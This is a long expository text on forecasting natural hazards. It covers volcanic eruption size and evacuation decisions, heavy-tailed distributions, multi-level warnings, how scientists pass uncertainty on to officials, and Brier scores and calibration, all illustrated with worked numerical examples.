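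Officials can also use high percentiles to check a decision they have made with the mean. Liou and Abrahamson suggest designing a structure for the mean hazard, then examining what would happen to it if a higher percentile were correct. If it would be badly damaged, emergency planners can prepare for that without the owner having to pay for a stronger building. Liou and Abrahamson warn, however, that the true hazard at a site will often lie outside the range of a highly simplified model, so even a structure that passes this check may face stronger shaking than its designers considered.

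## Forecasting severity and acting on it

Two volcanoes with the same chance of erupting may need different precautions if one is more likely to produce a large eruption. Suppose each has a 10% chance of erupting this year, and a small eruption would cause a loss of 1 million, a medium one 10 million and a large one 100 million.

| Volcano | Small | Medium | Large | Expected loss this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
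| A | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0.91 |
| B | 60% | 20% | 20% | 2.26 |

If volcano A erupts, the expected loss is 0.6 × 1 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.05 × 100, or 9.1. Multiplying by the 10% chance of an eruption gives 0.91. The expected loss at B is two and a half times as high, and nearly 90% of it comes from large eruptions. A forecast that gave only the eruption probability and the most likely size would be the same for both volcanoes.

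### How far to evacuate

Suppose evacuating an inner zone costs 0.3 million and evacuating a wider zone that includes it costs 1 million. Evacuating the inner zone would prevent the whole loss from a small or medium eruption, but only 30 million of the 100 million loss from a large one. Evacuating the wider zone would prevent the whole loss from an eruption of any of these sizes. The table adds the cost of each evacuation to the expected loss that remains.

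| Volcano | No evacuation | Inner zone | Wider zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| B | 2.26 | 1.70 | 1.00 |

Officials should evacuate only the inner zone at A, but the wider zone at B. Extending the evacuation costs an extra 0.7 million, and it prevents an extra 70 million in losses only if the eruption is large. The cost-loss ratio for the extension is therefore 1%, so officials should extend the evacuation only where the probability of a large eruption is above 1%. That probability is 0.5% at A and 2% at B.

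At a third volcano, forecasters may not know whether A's or B's size probabilities apply. If they consider both equally likely, the mean probability that an eruption will be large is 12.5%. The chance of a large eruption this year is then 1.25%, which is enough to justify clearing the wider zone.

This calculation assumes that the eruption probability and the size probabilities are independent. Fresh, gas-rich magma could raise both the chance of an eruption and the chance that it is large. If the true figures are equally likely to be a 5% chance of eruption with 5% of eruptions large, or a 15% chance with 20% large, the chance of a large eruption is about 1.6%.

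Each extension of a zone also tends to displace more people than the last, although fewer eruptions reach that far. If people live evenly across the area, widening a circular zone from 10 km to 15 km adds 1.25 times the original area and population, and widening it again to 20 km adds another 1.75 times.

### Size classes

Forecasters often estimate the probabilities of different eruption sizes from the worldwide record. Papale (2018), in *Global time-size distribution of volcanic eruptions on Earth*, combined two databases and used 2,550 eruptions from the periods when the record for each size class looked complete. More than 99% of eruptions were VEI 4 or lower. From VEI 3 upwards, the frequencies roughly followed a power law, with the number of eruptions falling by a factor of about nine for each tenfold increase in volume.

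The power law fits the largest eruptions less well. By Papale's rates, VEI 4 eruptions are 8 times rarer than VEI 3, but VEI 7 eruptions are 39 times rarer than VEI 6. Extending the power law from the VEI 3 rate gives a VEI 8 eruption about every 11,000 years, while the record gives one about every 78,000. Papale's statistical test did not reject the power law, but VEI 3 and 4 make up 98% of the frequencies it compared, so it could hardly have detected a different pattern among the largest eruptions.

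Published figures for the largest eruption classes also conflict. *The frequency of explosive volcanic eruptions in Southeast Asia* gives a 12% chance of a VEI 7 eruption there within a century, with a range of only 11% to 13%. Papale's rate implies 3.5% for the whole world. A region cannot have a higher probability than the world, so at least one figure must be wrong.

### From eruption size to a hazard curve

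A town's losses depend on the ash or the flows that reach it. The same eruption could bury the town or miss it, depending on the wind. To get the hazard curve, forecasters combine three sets of probabilities:

Pr(X > x) = p Σ Pr(s) Pr(X > x | s),

where p is the probability of an eruption, s is its size class and X is the intensity at the town. The formula assumes at most one eruption in the period. The last term can come from simulations of wind and ash, or from the distances that past flows travelled.

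Suppose the town is equally far from A and B, and simulations give these chances for the weight of ash on each square metre:

| Ash load | Small eruption | Medium | Large | Yearly chance from A | Yearly chance from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 kg | 5% | 30% | 60% | 1.65% | 2.1% |
| Over 300 kg | 0% | 10% | 40% | 0.55% | 1.0% |
| Over 1,000 kg | 0% | 1% | 20% | 0.14% | 0.42% |

The curves are close together for light ashfall and far apart for heavy ashfall, so a long record of light ashfall would barely help tell the volcanoes apart, even though B is three times as likely to drop more than a tonne of ash per square metre on the town.

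### Beyond the largest recorded event

Forecasters often need the probability of an intensity that nobody has recorded at the site. One method is to choose a high threshold u and fit a curve only to the events above it. *Characterization of the frequency of extreme events by the Generalized Pareto Distribution* explains why this is reasonable. Under general conditions, whatever the full distribution looks like, the amounts by which events exceed a high enough threshold approach one family of curves:

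Pr(X > u + y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets the typical excess over the threshold, and the shape ξ determines how heavy the tail is. If ξ is negative, the intensity has an upper limit. The curve is exponential if ξ is zero, and its tail approaches a power law if ξ is positive.

Suppose the threshold is 100 kg of ash per square metre and σ is 50 kg. Given a fall above the threshold, the chance of exceeding 150 kg is 35% if ξ is −0.1, 37% if it is 0 and 44% if it is 0.5. These figures are too close for a short record to distinguish. But the chance of exceeding 400 kg is 0.01%, 0.25% or 6% for the same three values of ξ.

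With enough data, the choice can be clear. Wolpert and colleagues tested both kinds of curve on the durations of their 177 lava-dome eruptions. The test rejected the exponential, with a p-value of about 10⁻²⁶, but did not reject the generalised Pareto, with a p-value of 0.16. Most individual volcanoes have far fewer events. Lowering the threshold provides more data but also brings in events for which the formula may not hold.

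Using the measured size of each event is usually better than recording only whether it passed the threshold of interest. Baggio and Muzy (2026), in *Forecasting rare exceedance events*, trained the same kind of neural network on either yes-or-no outcomes or full measurements to forecast strong wind and heavy rain in south-eastern France one to six hours ahead. Training on full measurements had a growing advantage as the threshold became rarer, because yes-or-no records don't distinguish a near miss from a calm day. The choice among reasonable distributions made little difference in their tests, but they had far more data than a volcano provides.

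### Four design floods on the Kamp

The Kamp River shows how much the choice of curve can matter with a shorter record. Marzocchi and Montanari fitted four curves to its flood record (lognormal, generalised extreme value, Pearson type 3 and Burr). At a yearly probability of 0.2%, each curve gives a different design flood, the flow that a flood defence should withstand.

Curves that fit the same data can give different estimates for rarer events. In a hypothetical river, two curves both give a 10% yearly chance of a flow above 100 cubic metres per second and a 2% chance of one above 160. The flow with a 0.2% yearly chance of being exceeded is 246 if the tail is exponential and 313 if it is a power law. A wall built for 246 would overflow about once in 220 years if the power law is correct, instead of once in 500. A wall built for 313 would overflow about once in 3,000 years if the exponential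 is correct, so its builders would have paid for more protection than they needed.

Marzocchi and Montanari propose fitting a distribution to the design floods from the different curves and letting officials choose a value from it. The distribution shows officials how much the curves disagree. If officials also know what a higher wall costs and what a flood would destroy, they can use the averaged curve to find the wall height with the lowest expected total cost.

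### Why an uncertain tail raises expected severity

In a simple Pareto distribution with a minimum loss of 1, the chance of a loss above x is x^(−α). The tail index α equals 1/ξ, where ξ is from the earlier formula, and a lower index means a heavier tail. The mean loss is α/(α − 1) when α is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

If the index α is 1.5, the mean is 3, and if α is 1.1, it is 11. A forecaster who considers both equally likely should expect a loss of 7. Using the middle index, 1.3, would give 4.3. The average is higher because the mean rises more steeply as α approaches 1, so lowering the index by 0.2 adds more to the mean than raising it by 0.2 removes. Uncertainty about the index also makes the forecast tail heavier. The chance of a loss above 10,000 is about 20 in a million when averaged over the two indices, and 6 in a million at 1.3.

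A short record is not enough to determine which index is right. The standard error of an estimated index α is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of events, so even 40 events would leave a standard error of about 0.2.

Earthquakes caused by pumping fluid underground provide a real example. The number of earthquakes falls by a factor of 10ᵇ for each unit increase in magnitude, and in *Hierarchical Bayesian modeling of fluid-induced seismicity*, Broccardo, Mignan and colleagues (2017) fitted values of the slope b from 0.77 to 1.6 at six sites. At the lowest slope, about 1 earthquake in 200 is at least three units above the minimum recorded magnitude. At the highest, it is about 1 in 63,000. The average of these two shares is about nine times the share at the middle slope. Broccardo and colleagues therefore start a new project with a distribution over b and narrow it as they record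 local earthquakes. They warn that forecasting with a single best estimate of b understates the uncertainty.

### Weitzman's argument

In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman used a similar argument to question cost-benefit analysis of climate change. Limited data leave the spread of possible outcomes uncertain. Averaging over the possible values of that spread can produce a heavy tail, even if the tail would be thin once the spread was known. If the value of an extra unit of consumption also rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, the harm from worse outcomes grows faster than their probability shrinks. The amount that society should give up today for a little more security can then be infinite. Weitzman concluded that, in practice, the answer depends on how bad the analyst allows the worst outcome to be.

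The Pareto distribution illustrates this dependence. Under Papale's power law, erupted volume has a Pareto index of 0.95 and therefore no finite mean. If losses had that index and a minimum of 1, capping each loss at 1,000 would give a mean of about 9, and raising the cap to a million would increase the mean to about 21.

William Nordhaus replied that the infinite expected loss depends on special assumptions about the tail and the value people place on avoiding ruin. Robert Pindyck argued that if that value has a limit, a thin-tailed distribution can justify as much spending as a heavy-tailed one. An infinite expected loss also gives officials no guidance if it remains infinite under every available policy, because they need to know how much of the loss each policy would prevent.

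The statistician Bruce Hill (1994), in *Bayesian Forecasting of Extreme Values in an Exchangeable Sequence*, had already called infinite predictions absurd in most real problems. He recommended assuming a power law only up to some multiple of the current record, usually no more than ten, and trying several multiples. The forecast still depends on the multiple chosen. With an index of 1, the next record should average about twice the current one if the multiple is 5, and nearly five times the current one if it is 100.

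Hill's limits suit wind speeds, where even a doubling of the record would be remarkable. Eruptions vary far more in size, so a volcano with a short history could exceed its record a hundredfold. The amount of magma available would be a better limit if scientists could measure it. An evacuation can save no more lives than there are people in the zone, so Weitzman's argument matters much more for the global effects of a super-eruption than for choosing a zone around one volcano.

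### Predicting the size of the next event

The methods so far describe the sizes of events in general, but current observations might narrow the range of possible sizes for the next one. Solar flares are a good test of this because the Sun produces many of them. *Uncertainty-Aware Solar Flare Regression* (Hong, Pandey and Aydin, 2026) used 10,380 magnetic images of the Sun to predict the strength of the largest flare in the next 24 hours, with an interval meant to contain the true value 90% of the time.

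One of Hong and colleagues' methods, conformal prediction, measures a trained model's errors on separate images. It finds the error size that 90% of those cases stay within, then adds that amount to each new prediction and subtracts it to get an interval. This works if the new cases are exchangeable with the separate images. The researchers also tried training the model to predict the two ends of the interval directly, and combining the two methods.

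Across four neural networks and the three methods, the intervals contained 75% to 87.5% of all outcomes. For flares of class M or stronger, which matter most, they contained only 36% to 76%. Conformal prediction had the highest coverage of these flares, at 68% to 76%. The intervals were also wide, with upper ends roughly 120 to 900 times the lower ends.

Hong and colleagues attribute the overall shortfall to differences between the calibration and testing months. Strong flares were also too rare in the calibration data to have much influence. If intervals contain 92% of ordinary outcomes and 50% of strong ones, and 5% of outcomes are strong, overall coverage is still about 90%. However, even good intervals would have somewhat low coverage of strong flares, because selecting cases by their extreme outcomes includes a larger share of misses. Separate intervals for days with different predicted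 strengths would more fairly test whether users can rely on them.

### Merapi in 2010

Merapi, on the Indonesian island of Java, normally erupts every four to six years, with pyroclastic flows that travel less than 8 to 10 km. In its rarer large eruptions, the flows easily travel 15 km and occasionally more than 20. According to USGS's *Thousands saved by accurate eruption forecasts of Mount Merapi, Indonesia* (2011), there was no sure way to tell in advance whether an eruption would be normal or large.

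*The 2010 explosive eruption of Java's Merapi volcano* (Surono, Jousset and colleagues, 2012) describes how the danger zone grew during the crisis. On 25 October, Indonesia's volcanology centre warned of an unusually large explosive eruption and called for evacuation within 10 km. The next day, flows travelled 8 km and killed 35 people who had refused to leave a village 7 km from the summit. On 3 November, the centre recommended extending the zone to 15 km on the western and southern sides. Less than an hour and a half later, flows reached 12 km without killing anyone.

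The largest explosion came just after midnight on 5 November. Its flow ran about 16 km down a valley and devastated the village of Bronggang before residents had evacuated. Many of the 367 deaths were there. Surono and colleagues say that the zone had been extended to 20 km several hours earlier. The Jerusalem Post's *Death toll from Indonesian volcano nears 100*, published during the crisis, reports a state volcanologist as saying that the extension came after the eruption. If Surono and colleagues are right, the evacuation was too late even though the forecast came in time. A zone therefore has to cover the area that flows might reach by the time people have left, as well as the area they reach now.

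Surono and colleagues estimate that the evacuations saved 10,000 to 20,000 lives, or 2.5% to 5% of the roughly 410,000 people displaced. They multiplied the 2,300 destroyed houses by four to eight residents each, which assumes that nearly everyone would have been at home and died. If evacuating each person cost 1% of the value of a life, as in Marzocchi and Woo's figures for Naples, evacuating the whole area would be worth the cost only if the probability of an eruption this large exceeded a threshold of between 20% and 40%. The threshold would be much lower close to the summit, where an evacuation would save a larger share of residents.

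The warning signs were unusually strong. The southern side of the summit moved outwards by about 3 metres before the first explosion, and in early November a new lava dome grew about a hundred times faster than those of recent eruptions. Surono and colleagues conclude that the signals were in proportion to the eruption's size. But Papale says that volcanologists have found no robust link between unrest signals and eruption size. He suspects that there may be none, because small and colossal eruptions seem to arise from the same processes.

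Merapi is a counterexample to the strongest version of that view, because the scientists recognised that something exceptional was coming. But on 6 November the dome grew even faster, and the larger eruption they feared did not happen. Signals like these can raise the probability of a large eruption without making it certain. If one in 28 Merapi eruptions is large, and strong signals are ten times as likely before a large eruption as before a small one, detecting them raises the probability from under 4% to 27%.

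### Warnings with several levels

Officials often choose among several warning levels, each with its own advice. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* (Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, 2016) proposes writing down the loss for every combination of warning level and severity, then issuing the warning with the lowest expected loss. Its example is heavy rain in Devon, England, with four warning levels and four severities.

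The table gives their hypothetical losses for a member of the public, which include the cost of precautions. The last two columns use an invented forecast of 30% very low, 20% low, 20% medium and 30% high severity.

| Warning | Very low | Low | Medium | High | Expected loss for the public | Expected loss for the forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 | 70 | 88 | 100 | 61.6 | 46 |
| Yellow | 4 | 38 | 46 | 52 | 33.6 | 29 |
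| Amber | 12 | 28 | 31 | 34 | 25.6 | 20 |
| Red | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25.0 | 33 |

Amber is the best warning for the forecaster to issue, even though red is best for the public. The last column uses a second hypothetical table, in which the forecaster loses reputation for getting the level wrong. A red warning followed by very little rain gives the forecaster a loss of 70, compared with 25 for the public.

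Using real rainfall forecasts, Economou and colleagues found that the public's losses sometimes justified a red warning but the forecaster's never did. The UK Met Office's tool combined likelihood and impact in a coloured grid, without stating any losses. It behaved much like the hypothetical forecaster, issuing only one red warning in the winter of 2013–14. This similarity shows why an agency should publish its losses, so that people can see whose interests the warnings serve. Both loss tables are invented, however, so the tool was not necessarily wrong.

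The same method works for volcanoes if each warning level means evacuating a different zone. It uses the whole severity distribution, so a small chance of a very large eruption can justify the highest level even when a small eruption is much more likely.

### Warnings as events become rarer

Rare events are hard to warn about because almost every warning is a false alarm. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considers repeated yes-or-no warnings of independent events. Let s be the frequency of the event and r the cost-loss ratio. The hit rate H is the share of events that get a warning, and the false alarm rate F is the share of quiet periods that get one. When s is below r, warnings reduce the expected loss only if

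H/F > [r/(1 − r)] × [(1 − s)/s].

With a cost-loss ratio of 10%, the hit rate must be more than 3.2 times the false alarm rate for an event that happens on one day in 30, and 111 times for one that happens on one day in 1,000.

The condition also limits the number of warnings per event to less than H/r. With the same cost-loss ratio, a system that catches half of all events is limited to fewer than five warnings per event, and one that catches 5% to fewer than one warning for every two events. Stephenson notes that hit rates typically fall towards zero as events become more extreme, and concludes that useful warnings must then be much rarer than the events.

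This conclusion depends on the hit rate falling faster than the cost-loss ratio. Stephenson argues that the ratio cannot shrink to zero, because losses have an upper limit. But large eruptions may give stronger signals than small ones, as they did at Merapi, and an evacuation may cost very little compared with the lives at risk. With a hit rate of 30% and a cost-loss ratio of 1%, up to 30 warnings per event would be worthwhile.

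Someone who mainly fears a very bad month should accept more false alarms than someone who wants the lowest average loss. Stephenson's example has 30 days, one event a month on average and a cost-loss ratio of 10%. A false alarm rate of 8% minimizes the average loss, but a rate of 23% minimizes the loss exceeded in only one month in a hundred. The higher rate means about seven warnings a month instead of three. It cuts the chance of two or more events without a warning in a month from 10% to about 3%, but raises the average loss almost to what it would be with no warnings.

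## Reporting the forecast to those who decide

Officials need to know the probability of an eruption to weigh false alarms against missed eruptions, but many never receive it. Papale (2017) reports in *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels* that most short-term eruption forecasts are given as alert levels, often on a four-colour scale. Papale would replace alert levels with probabilities, preferably expressed as distributions.

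Marzocchi and Montanari call a forecast complete if it includes both aleatory variability and epistemic uncertainty and keeps the two separate. Officials need further details before they can use it. *Scientific communication of uncertainty during volcanic emergencies* (Marti, 2015) lists the questions they are sure to ask in a crisis: whether the volcano will erupt, when, where, in what style and on what scale. *Using Statistics to Quantify and Communicate Uncertainty During Volcanic Crises* (Sobradelo and Martí, 2017) adds that forecasters should always give a measure of the probability's variability and explain that they assume the future will resemble their data.

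### A complete statement and a poor one

The table sets a complete statement for Mount Orlen, an invented volcano that has become restless, beside a poor one.

| Part of the forecast | Complete statement | Poor statement |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An explosive eruption that drops ash outside the crater | "Increased activity" |
| Window | Noon on 1 March to noon on 31 March | "In the near future" |
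| Forecast probability | 12% | "An eruption is possible" |
| Probability interval | 3.5% to 24% (5th to 95th percentile) | "There is considerable uncertainty" |
| Basis of the interval | 23 episodes of unrest at similar volcanoes, 2 of which led to an eruption within 30 days. The interval does not cover the chance that these volcanoes are a poor guide to Mount Orlen. | "Expert assessment" |
| Severity if it erupts | 70% small (pyroclastic flows stay within 3 km), 25% medium (within 8 km), 5% large (flows reach the town, 12 km away) | "It could be large" |
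| Chance that flows reach the town in the window | 0.6% | None |
| What would change the forecast | A flight on 3 March will look for sulphur dioxide. The probability of eruption will rise to about 35% if the crew find it and fall to about 6% if they do not. | "We are monitoring the situation" |

The 12% and its interval come from the beta calculation for short records, which here starts with all frequencies equally plausible. The last row is based on the assumption that sulphur dioxide appears before 60% of eruptions and in 15% of episodes that end without an eruption.

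The 0.6% is 12% multiplied by 5%. Without the 0.6%, a hurried reader could mistake the 5% for the chance that a flow will reach the town this month. Multiplying the ends of the interval by 5% gives a range of about 0.2% to 1.2%, but the true range is wider because the 5% is itself an estimate.

The poor statement would be true whether the probability of eruption was 1% or 60%, so nobody could show it was wrong. Marti warns that words such as "probable" and "doubtful" have no clear definition.

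Forecasters also need to settle on the wording of the question, because it can affect their own answers. Donovan, Eiser and Sparks (2017, *Expert opinion and probabilistic volcanic risk assessment*) asked scientists at volcano observatories how likely their own volcano was to have a major eruption within 3, 30 and 300 years. They answered on a verbal scale and as "1 chance in" some number, and also gave the number of years within which they were certain it would erupt. Of the 70 respondents, 71% gave answers that were inconsistent in some way. Such mistakes are easy to make. For example, someone might multiply a 10% chance in 3 years by ten to get a 100% chance in 30 years, but at a constant rate the chance is 65%.

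### Who sets the threshold

Under the hazard–risk separation principle, scientists supply the probabilities and the authorities decide which probability is high enough to act on. Jordan, Marzocchi and colleagues (2014), in *Operational earthquake forecasting can enhance earthquake preparedness*, ask seismologists for a complete description of the hazard, covering the chance of an earthquake and the chance of strong shaking. As Papale quotes the principle, such information "should be developed independently of its applications to risk assessment and mitigation". The threshold for action depends on costs, feasibility and social priorities, which scientists have no mandate to settle for everyone else. Jordan, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, had already recommended basing alert thresholds on cost-benefit analysis.

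Marzocchi and Montanari say that people often neglect the principle. Papale attributes much of this neglect to alert levels. A volcano's condition has no natural step between yellow and orange, so the step matters only because people act on it. A volcanologist who raises the level is therefore making a decision for society, even if the scale mentions no action.

Papale cites research by Carina Fearnley at five US observatories, where scientists felt obliged to consider the social and political effects of changing the volcanic alert level, even though they were officially supposed to judge by the science alone. In Italy, the civil protection department formally sets the level, but Papale expects its scientific advisers to feel the same pressure. Japan's Meteorological Agency issues alert levels that specify what people should do.

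Officials can also cause the problem. Marzocchi and Montanari warn that officials may never say how much risk they will accept, in which case scientists have to guess.

Fearnley drew the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. She suggested that observatories would benefit from discussing social risks openly when they set alert levels, as some in Indonesia and the Philippines do. The 2010 eruption of Merapi gives her view some support. A single Indonesian centre both forecast the danger and called for evacuations. It made one of those calls less than an hour and a half before flows went beyond the previous danger zone, and that time might have run out if a second body had first had to weigh the costs.

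Papale accepts alert levels when speed is crucial, as in warning aircraft about ash, or when precautions are cheap. In *Reducing the volcanic risk in the frame of the hazard/risk separation principle*, Marzocchi, Papale and colleagues (2021) similarly say that separating hazard from risk may matter little when action is cheap and an eruption is likely. They consider the separation essential when scientists are very uncertain and the action is expensive, such as evacuating a large city.

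Officials can keep the roles separate without losing time if they set their thresholds before a crisis. Suppose the authorities near Mount Orlen have agreed to evacuate the town when the chance of a flow reaching it passes 1%. At 0.6%, they would wait. If the flight on 3 March finds sulphur dioxide, the chance will rise to 35% × 5%, or about 1.8%, and they will evacuate. They can book the buses on 1 March, before the flight, and a later inquiry can check who decided what.

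The separation can't be complete, because scientists need to know which forecasts officials can use. If evacuating a town takes three days, a forecast for the next 24 hours is little help. Bretton, Gottsmann and Christie (2018), in *Hazard communication by volcanologists*, point out that there are no formal quality standards for fitting hazard assessments to decision-makers' needs.

### Tsunami warnings in the Mediterranean

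Tsunami warning centres in the Mediterranean aim to issue alerts within 10 to 15 minutes of an earthquake. They look up the alert level for each stretch of coast in a decision matrix, a table based on the earthquake's magnitude, its location and its distance from that coast. The designers allow for uncertainty by making the table cautious, but its users cannot see how cautious it is.

Selva, Lorito and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic tsunami forecasting for early warning*, propose calculating a distribution of wave heights for each point on the coast. They combine simulations of many possible earthquakes that fit the first readings, weighting each by its probability. For a 2003 earthquake in Algeria, they combined about 15,000 simulations. The authorities choose a percentile in advance, and the wave height at that percentile determines the alert level.

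The choice of percentile is a value judgement. If the highest alert is for waves above 50 cm, choosing the 99th percentile means issuing it wherever the chance of such a wave is more than 1%, and choosing the median means issuing it only where the chance is more than 50%. The percentile therefore works like a cost-loss ratio, and it avoids the objections to acting on a high percentile of a second-order distribution.

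Selva and colleagues compared the methods on 13 earthquakes, at coastal points with observations. They counted a false alarm when the alert level was higher than the waves justified, and a missed alarm when it was lower.

| Method | Missed alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matrix | About 3% | About 55% |
| Single best-matching simulation | 11% | About 3% |
| Median of the distribution | 14% | Under 1% |
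| 99th percentile of the distribution | Under 1% | 53% |

The matrix produced slightly more false alarms than a rule that acts on a 1% chance, and also missed more alarms. Officials might well want to be that cautious, but they can't choose their level of caution using a table of magnitudes and distances. The exact percentages are uncertain, because seven of the 13 earthquakes produced no observed tsunami and points along the same coast tend to share errors. Most of the tests were also retrospective, although the system was in place before two of the earthquakes, both in 2020.

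A matrix can also turn a tiny change in the data into a large change in the warning. After one of those two earthquakes, between the Greek island of Samos and the Turkish city of Izmir, early estimates of the magnitude varied around 7.0, a boundary in the Italian centre's matrix. Crossing it would have raised the number of coastal points under alert from 297 to 1,107. The same change would have moved the probabilities in a distribution only slightly.

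### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports uncertainty on two scales, likelihood and confidence. Likelihood is the chance of a defined outcome, expressed in terms that each cover a range of probabilities. "Unlikely", for example, means 33% or less. Confidence is a verbal rating of how well experts understand the matter and how much they agree.

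On these scales, an eruption of Mount Orlen would be "unlikely", with low confidence. An official with a cost-loss ratio of 10% could not tell whether to act, because "unlikely" covers probabilities above and below that threshold. The official would also not know how far new evidence might move the forecast, which the interval of 3.5% to 24% indicates.

The risk researchers Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn criticised the IPCC's approach in 2015. According to Marzocchi and Montanari, they objected that the panel does not define precisely how likelihood relates to probability. Aven and Renn called for explicit definitions of aleatory variability and epistemic uncertainty, and a clear distinction between them.

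Without that definition, officials cannot tell how to use a forecast of "12%, with low confidence". It could mean that the forecasters have already averaged over everything they do not know, so officials can compare the 12% directly with their threshold. It could also mean that the 12% comes from one doubtful model, and that a full average might be 5% or 25%.

Marzocchi and Montanari still regard the two scales as a step in the right direction. A confidence rating can reflect doubts that are hard to include in an interval, such as whether the 23 episodes come from suitable volcanoes. It works best alongside the interval, with the reason for the doubt stated in words.

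### How readers respond to a range

Scientists often worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). Some participants read a single figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Others also saw a numerical range, or were told in words that the figure was uncertain and could be higher or lower. The table gives the pooled effects compared with the single figure, in standard deviations.

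| Measure | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Giving a range slightly reduced people's trust in the number and barely affected their trust in the source. The verbal statement reduced trust more, which is another reason not to write only "there is considerable uncertainty". In a further experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw one of three versions of a live article on unemployment. Adding a range to the unemployment rate made it seem slightly more uncertain, but had no detectable effect on readers' trust or mood.

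These figures described the present or the past. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested something closer to a forecast probability in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, they told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale but did not significantly change trust in its source. In a second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, giving a range around current or predicted deaths did not significantly change trust in the number or its source.

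Readers may notice that a forecast includes a range without using its width, even though the width distinguishes a well-recorded volcano from a poorly understood one. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width in one of the online experiments, participants found the number about equally uncertain each time. In the second COVID-19 study, participants found figures with a range no more uncertain than figures without one. A forecaster could help by explaining the width, for example by adding that the range is wide because only two of the comparable episodes led to an eruption.

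Average effects can also hide differences between people. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies of environmental health risks in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as the opposite. In small focus groups on breast-cancer screening, a confidence interval confused women with less education and lowered their trust in the information, but women with more education generally wanted patients to see the interval.

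The evidence on worry is even weaker, because the BBC readers rated their mood after reading about unemployment. Someone who may have to leave home could react very differently to a range of 3.5% to 24%.

### Interviews with communicators

Between December 2024 and September 2025, the RETURN project, the Italian research programme behind Marzocchi and Montanari's paper, interviewed 32 professional risk communicators. They worked for municipalities, civil protection agencies and research institutions, or as freelance consultants. Their terminology and skills differed so much that Marzocchi and Montanari describe the field as still in a pioneering phase, with no generally accepted strategy.

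Marzocchi and Montanari also describe several ways communication can fail. People mistake detail for precision, so they may demand a forecast for their own street and then dismiss one that is accurate only for the region. Traffic-light colours make risks just above and just below a boundary look sharply different. A familiar comparison, such as the chance that a child has a nut allergy, can make a very small probability easier to grasp, but a frightening story can persuade people instead of informing them.

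Interviews of this kind can reveal problems that a researcher would not have thought to test. They can't show how common a practice is, because the 32 professionals are not a representative sample. They also can't show whether it works, because the interviewers heard from the communicators and not from their audiences. A communicator may believe that officials understood an interval when the officials looked only at its upper end. To test whether a practice works, researchers could give officials the same forecast in different forms, ask each official whether to evacuate, and compare the decisions.

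## Testing forecast probabilities when events are few

A clearly worded forecast can still give the wrong probability. The direct test is to compare many forecasts with what happened.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pₖ − oₖ)².

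Lower scores are better. A forecast of 12% scores 0.014 if no eruption follows and 0.774 if one does. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. For the same forecast, it is 0.13 without an eruption and 2.12 with one.

Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters can expect to do best by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, the expected Brier score is

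q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²,

which is smallest when p equals q. The average absolute difference between forecast and outcome looks just as sensible but is not proper. Someone who believes 12% can expect a score of 0.21 for reporting 12% and only 0.12 for reporting zero, so this rule rewards forecasters for denying the risk.

The two proper scores, Brier and logarithmic, treat very small probabilities differently. Suppose an eruption occurs after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.01%. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. A forecaster who gave 0% gets an infinite logarithmic score, which no later forecasts can offset. This penalty is harsh, but a forecast of zero may persuade people to stay near the volcano.

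### Calibration and skill

A forecaster is well calibrated if events follow 20% of their 20% forecasts, 50% of their 50% forecasts, and so on. A reliability diagram plots this observed share against the forecast probability. Points on the diagonal show good calibration, and points below it show that the forecasts were too high.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful, because someone who gives the long-term average every time is also well calibrated. Skill measures the improvement over a simple baseline of this kind:

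skill = 1 − (score of the forecasts)/(score of the baseline).

Suppose a volcano has 12 eruptions in 100 windows. Instruments show unrest in 20 of the windows, and 8 of the eruptions occur in those. Three forecasters use this information differently:

| Forecaster | Forecast during unrest | Forecast otherwise | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 12% | 12% | 0.106 | 0% |
| Ben | 40% | 5% | 0.086 | 19% |
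| Carla | 80% | 10% | 0.120 | −14% |

Anna and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but only Ben has skill. Carla separates the dangerous windows from the others as well as Ben does, yet scores worse than Anna because her probabilities are twice as high as they should be. Halving them would give her Ben's score, but nobody would know to do this with only a few eruptions on record.

### Twenty-six years of solar flare forecasts

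Solar flares are common enough for a thorough test of forecast probabilities. The US Space Weather Prediction Center gives the probability of at least one M-class flare, and of at least one X-class flare, on each of the next three days. X-class flares are the strongest, and each class is ten times as strong as the one below it. Forecasters start from past flare rates for each type of sunspot group and adjust them by judgement.

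*Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)* (Camporeale and Berger, 2025) compared the forecasts with the outcomes on 9,828 days. M-class flares occurred on 2,021 of those days and X-class flares on 254. For M-class flares, the forecasts were generally well calibrated 24 hours ahead but too confident at longer range. When forecasters gave an 80% chance 72 hours ahead, a flare followed only 60% of the time.

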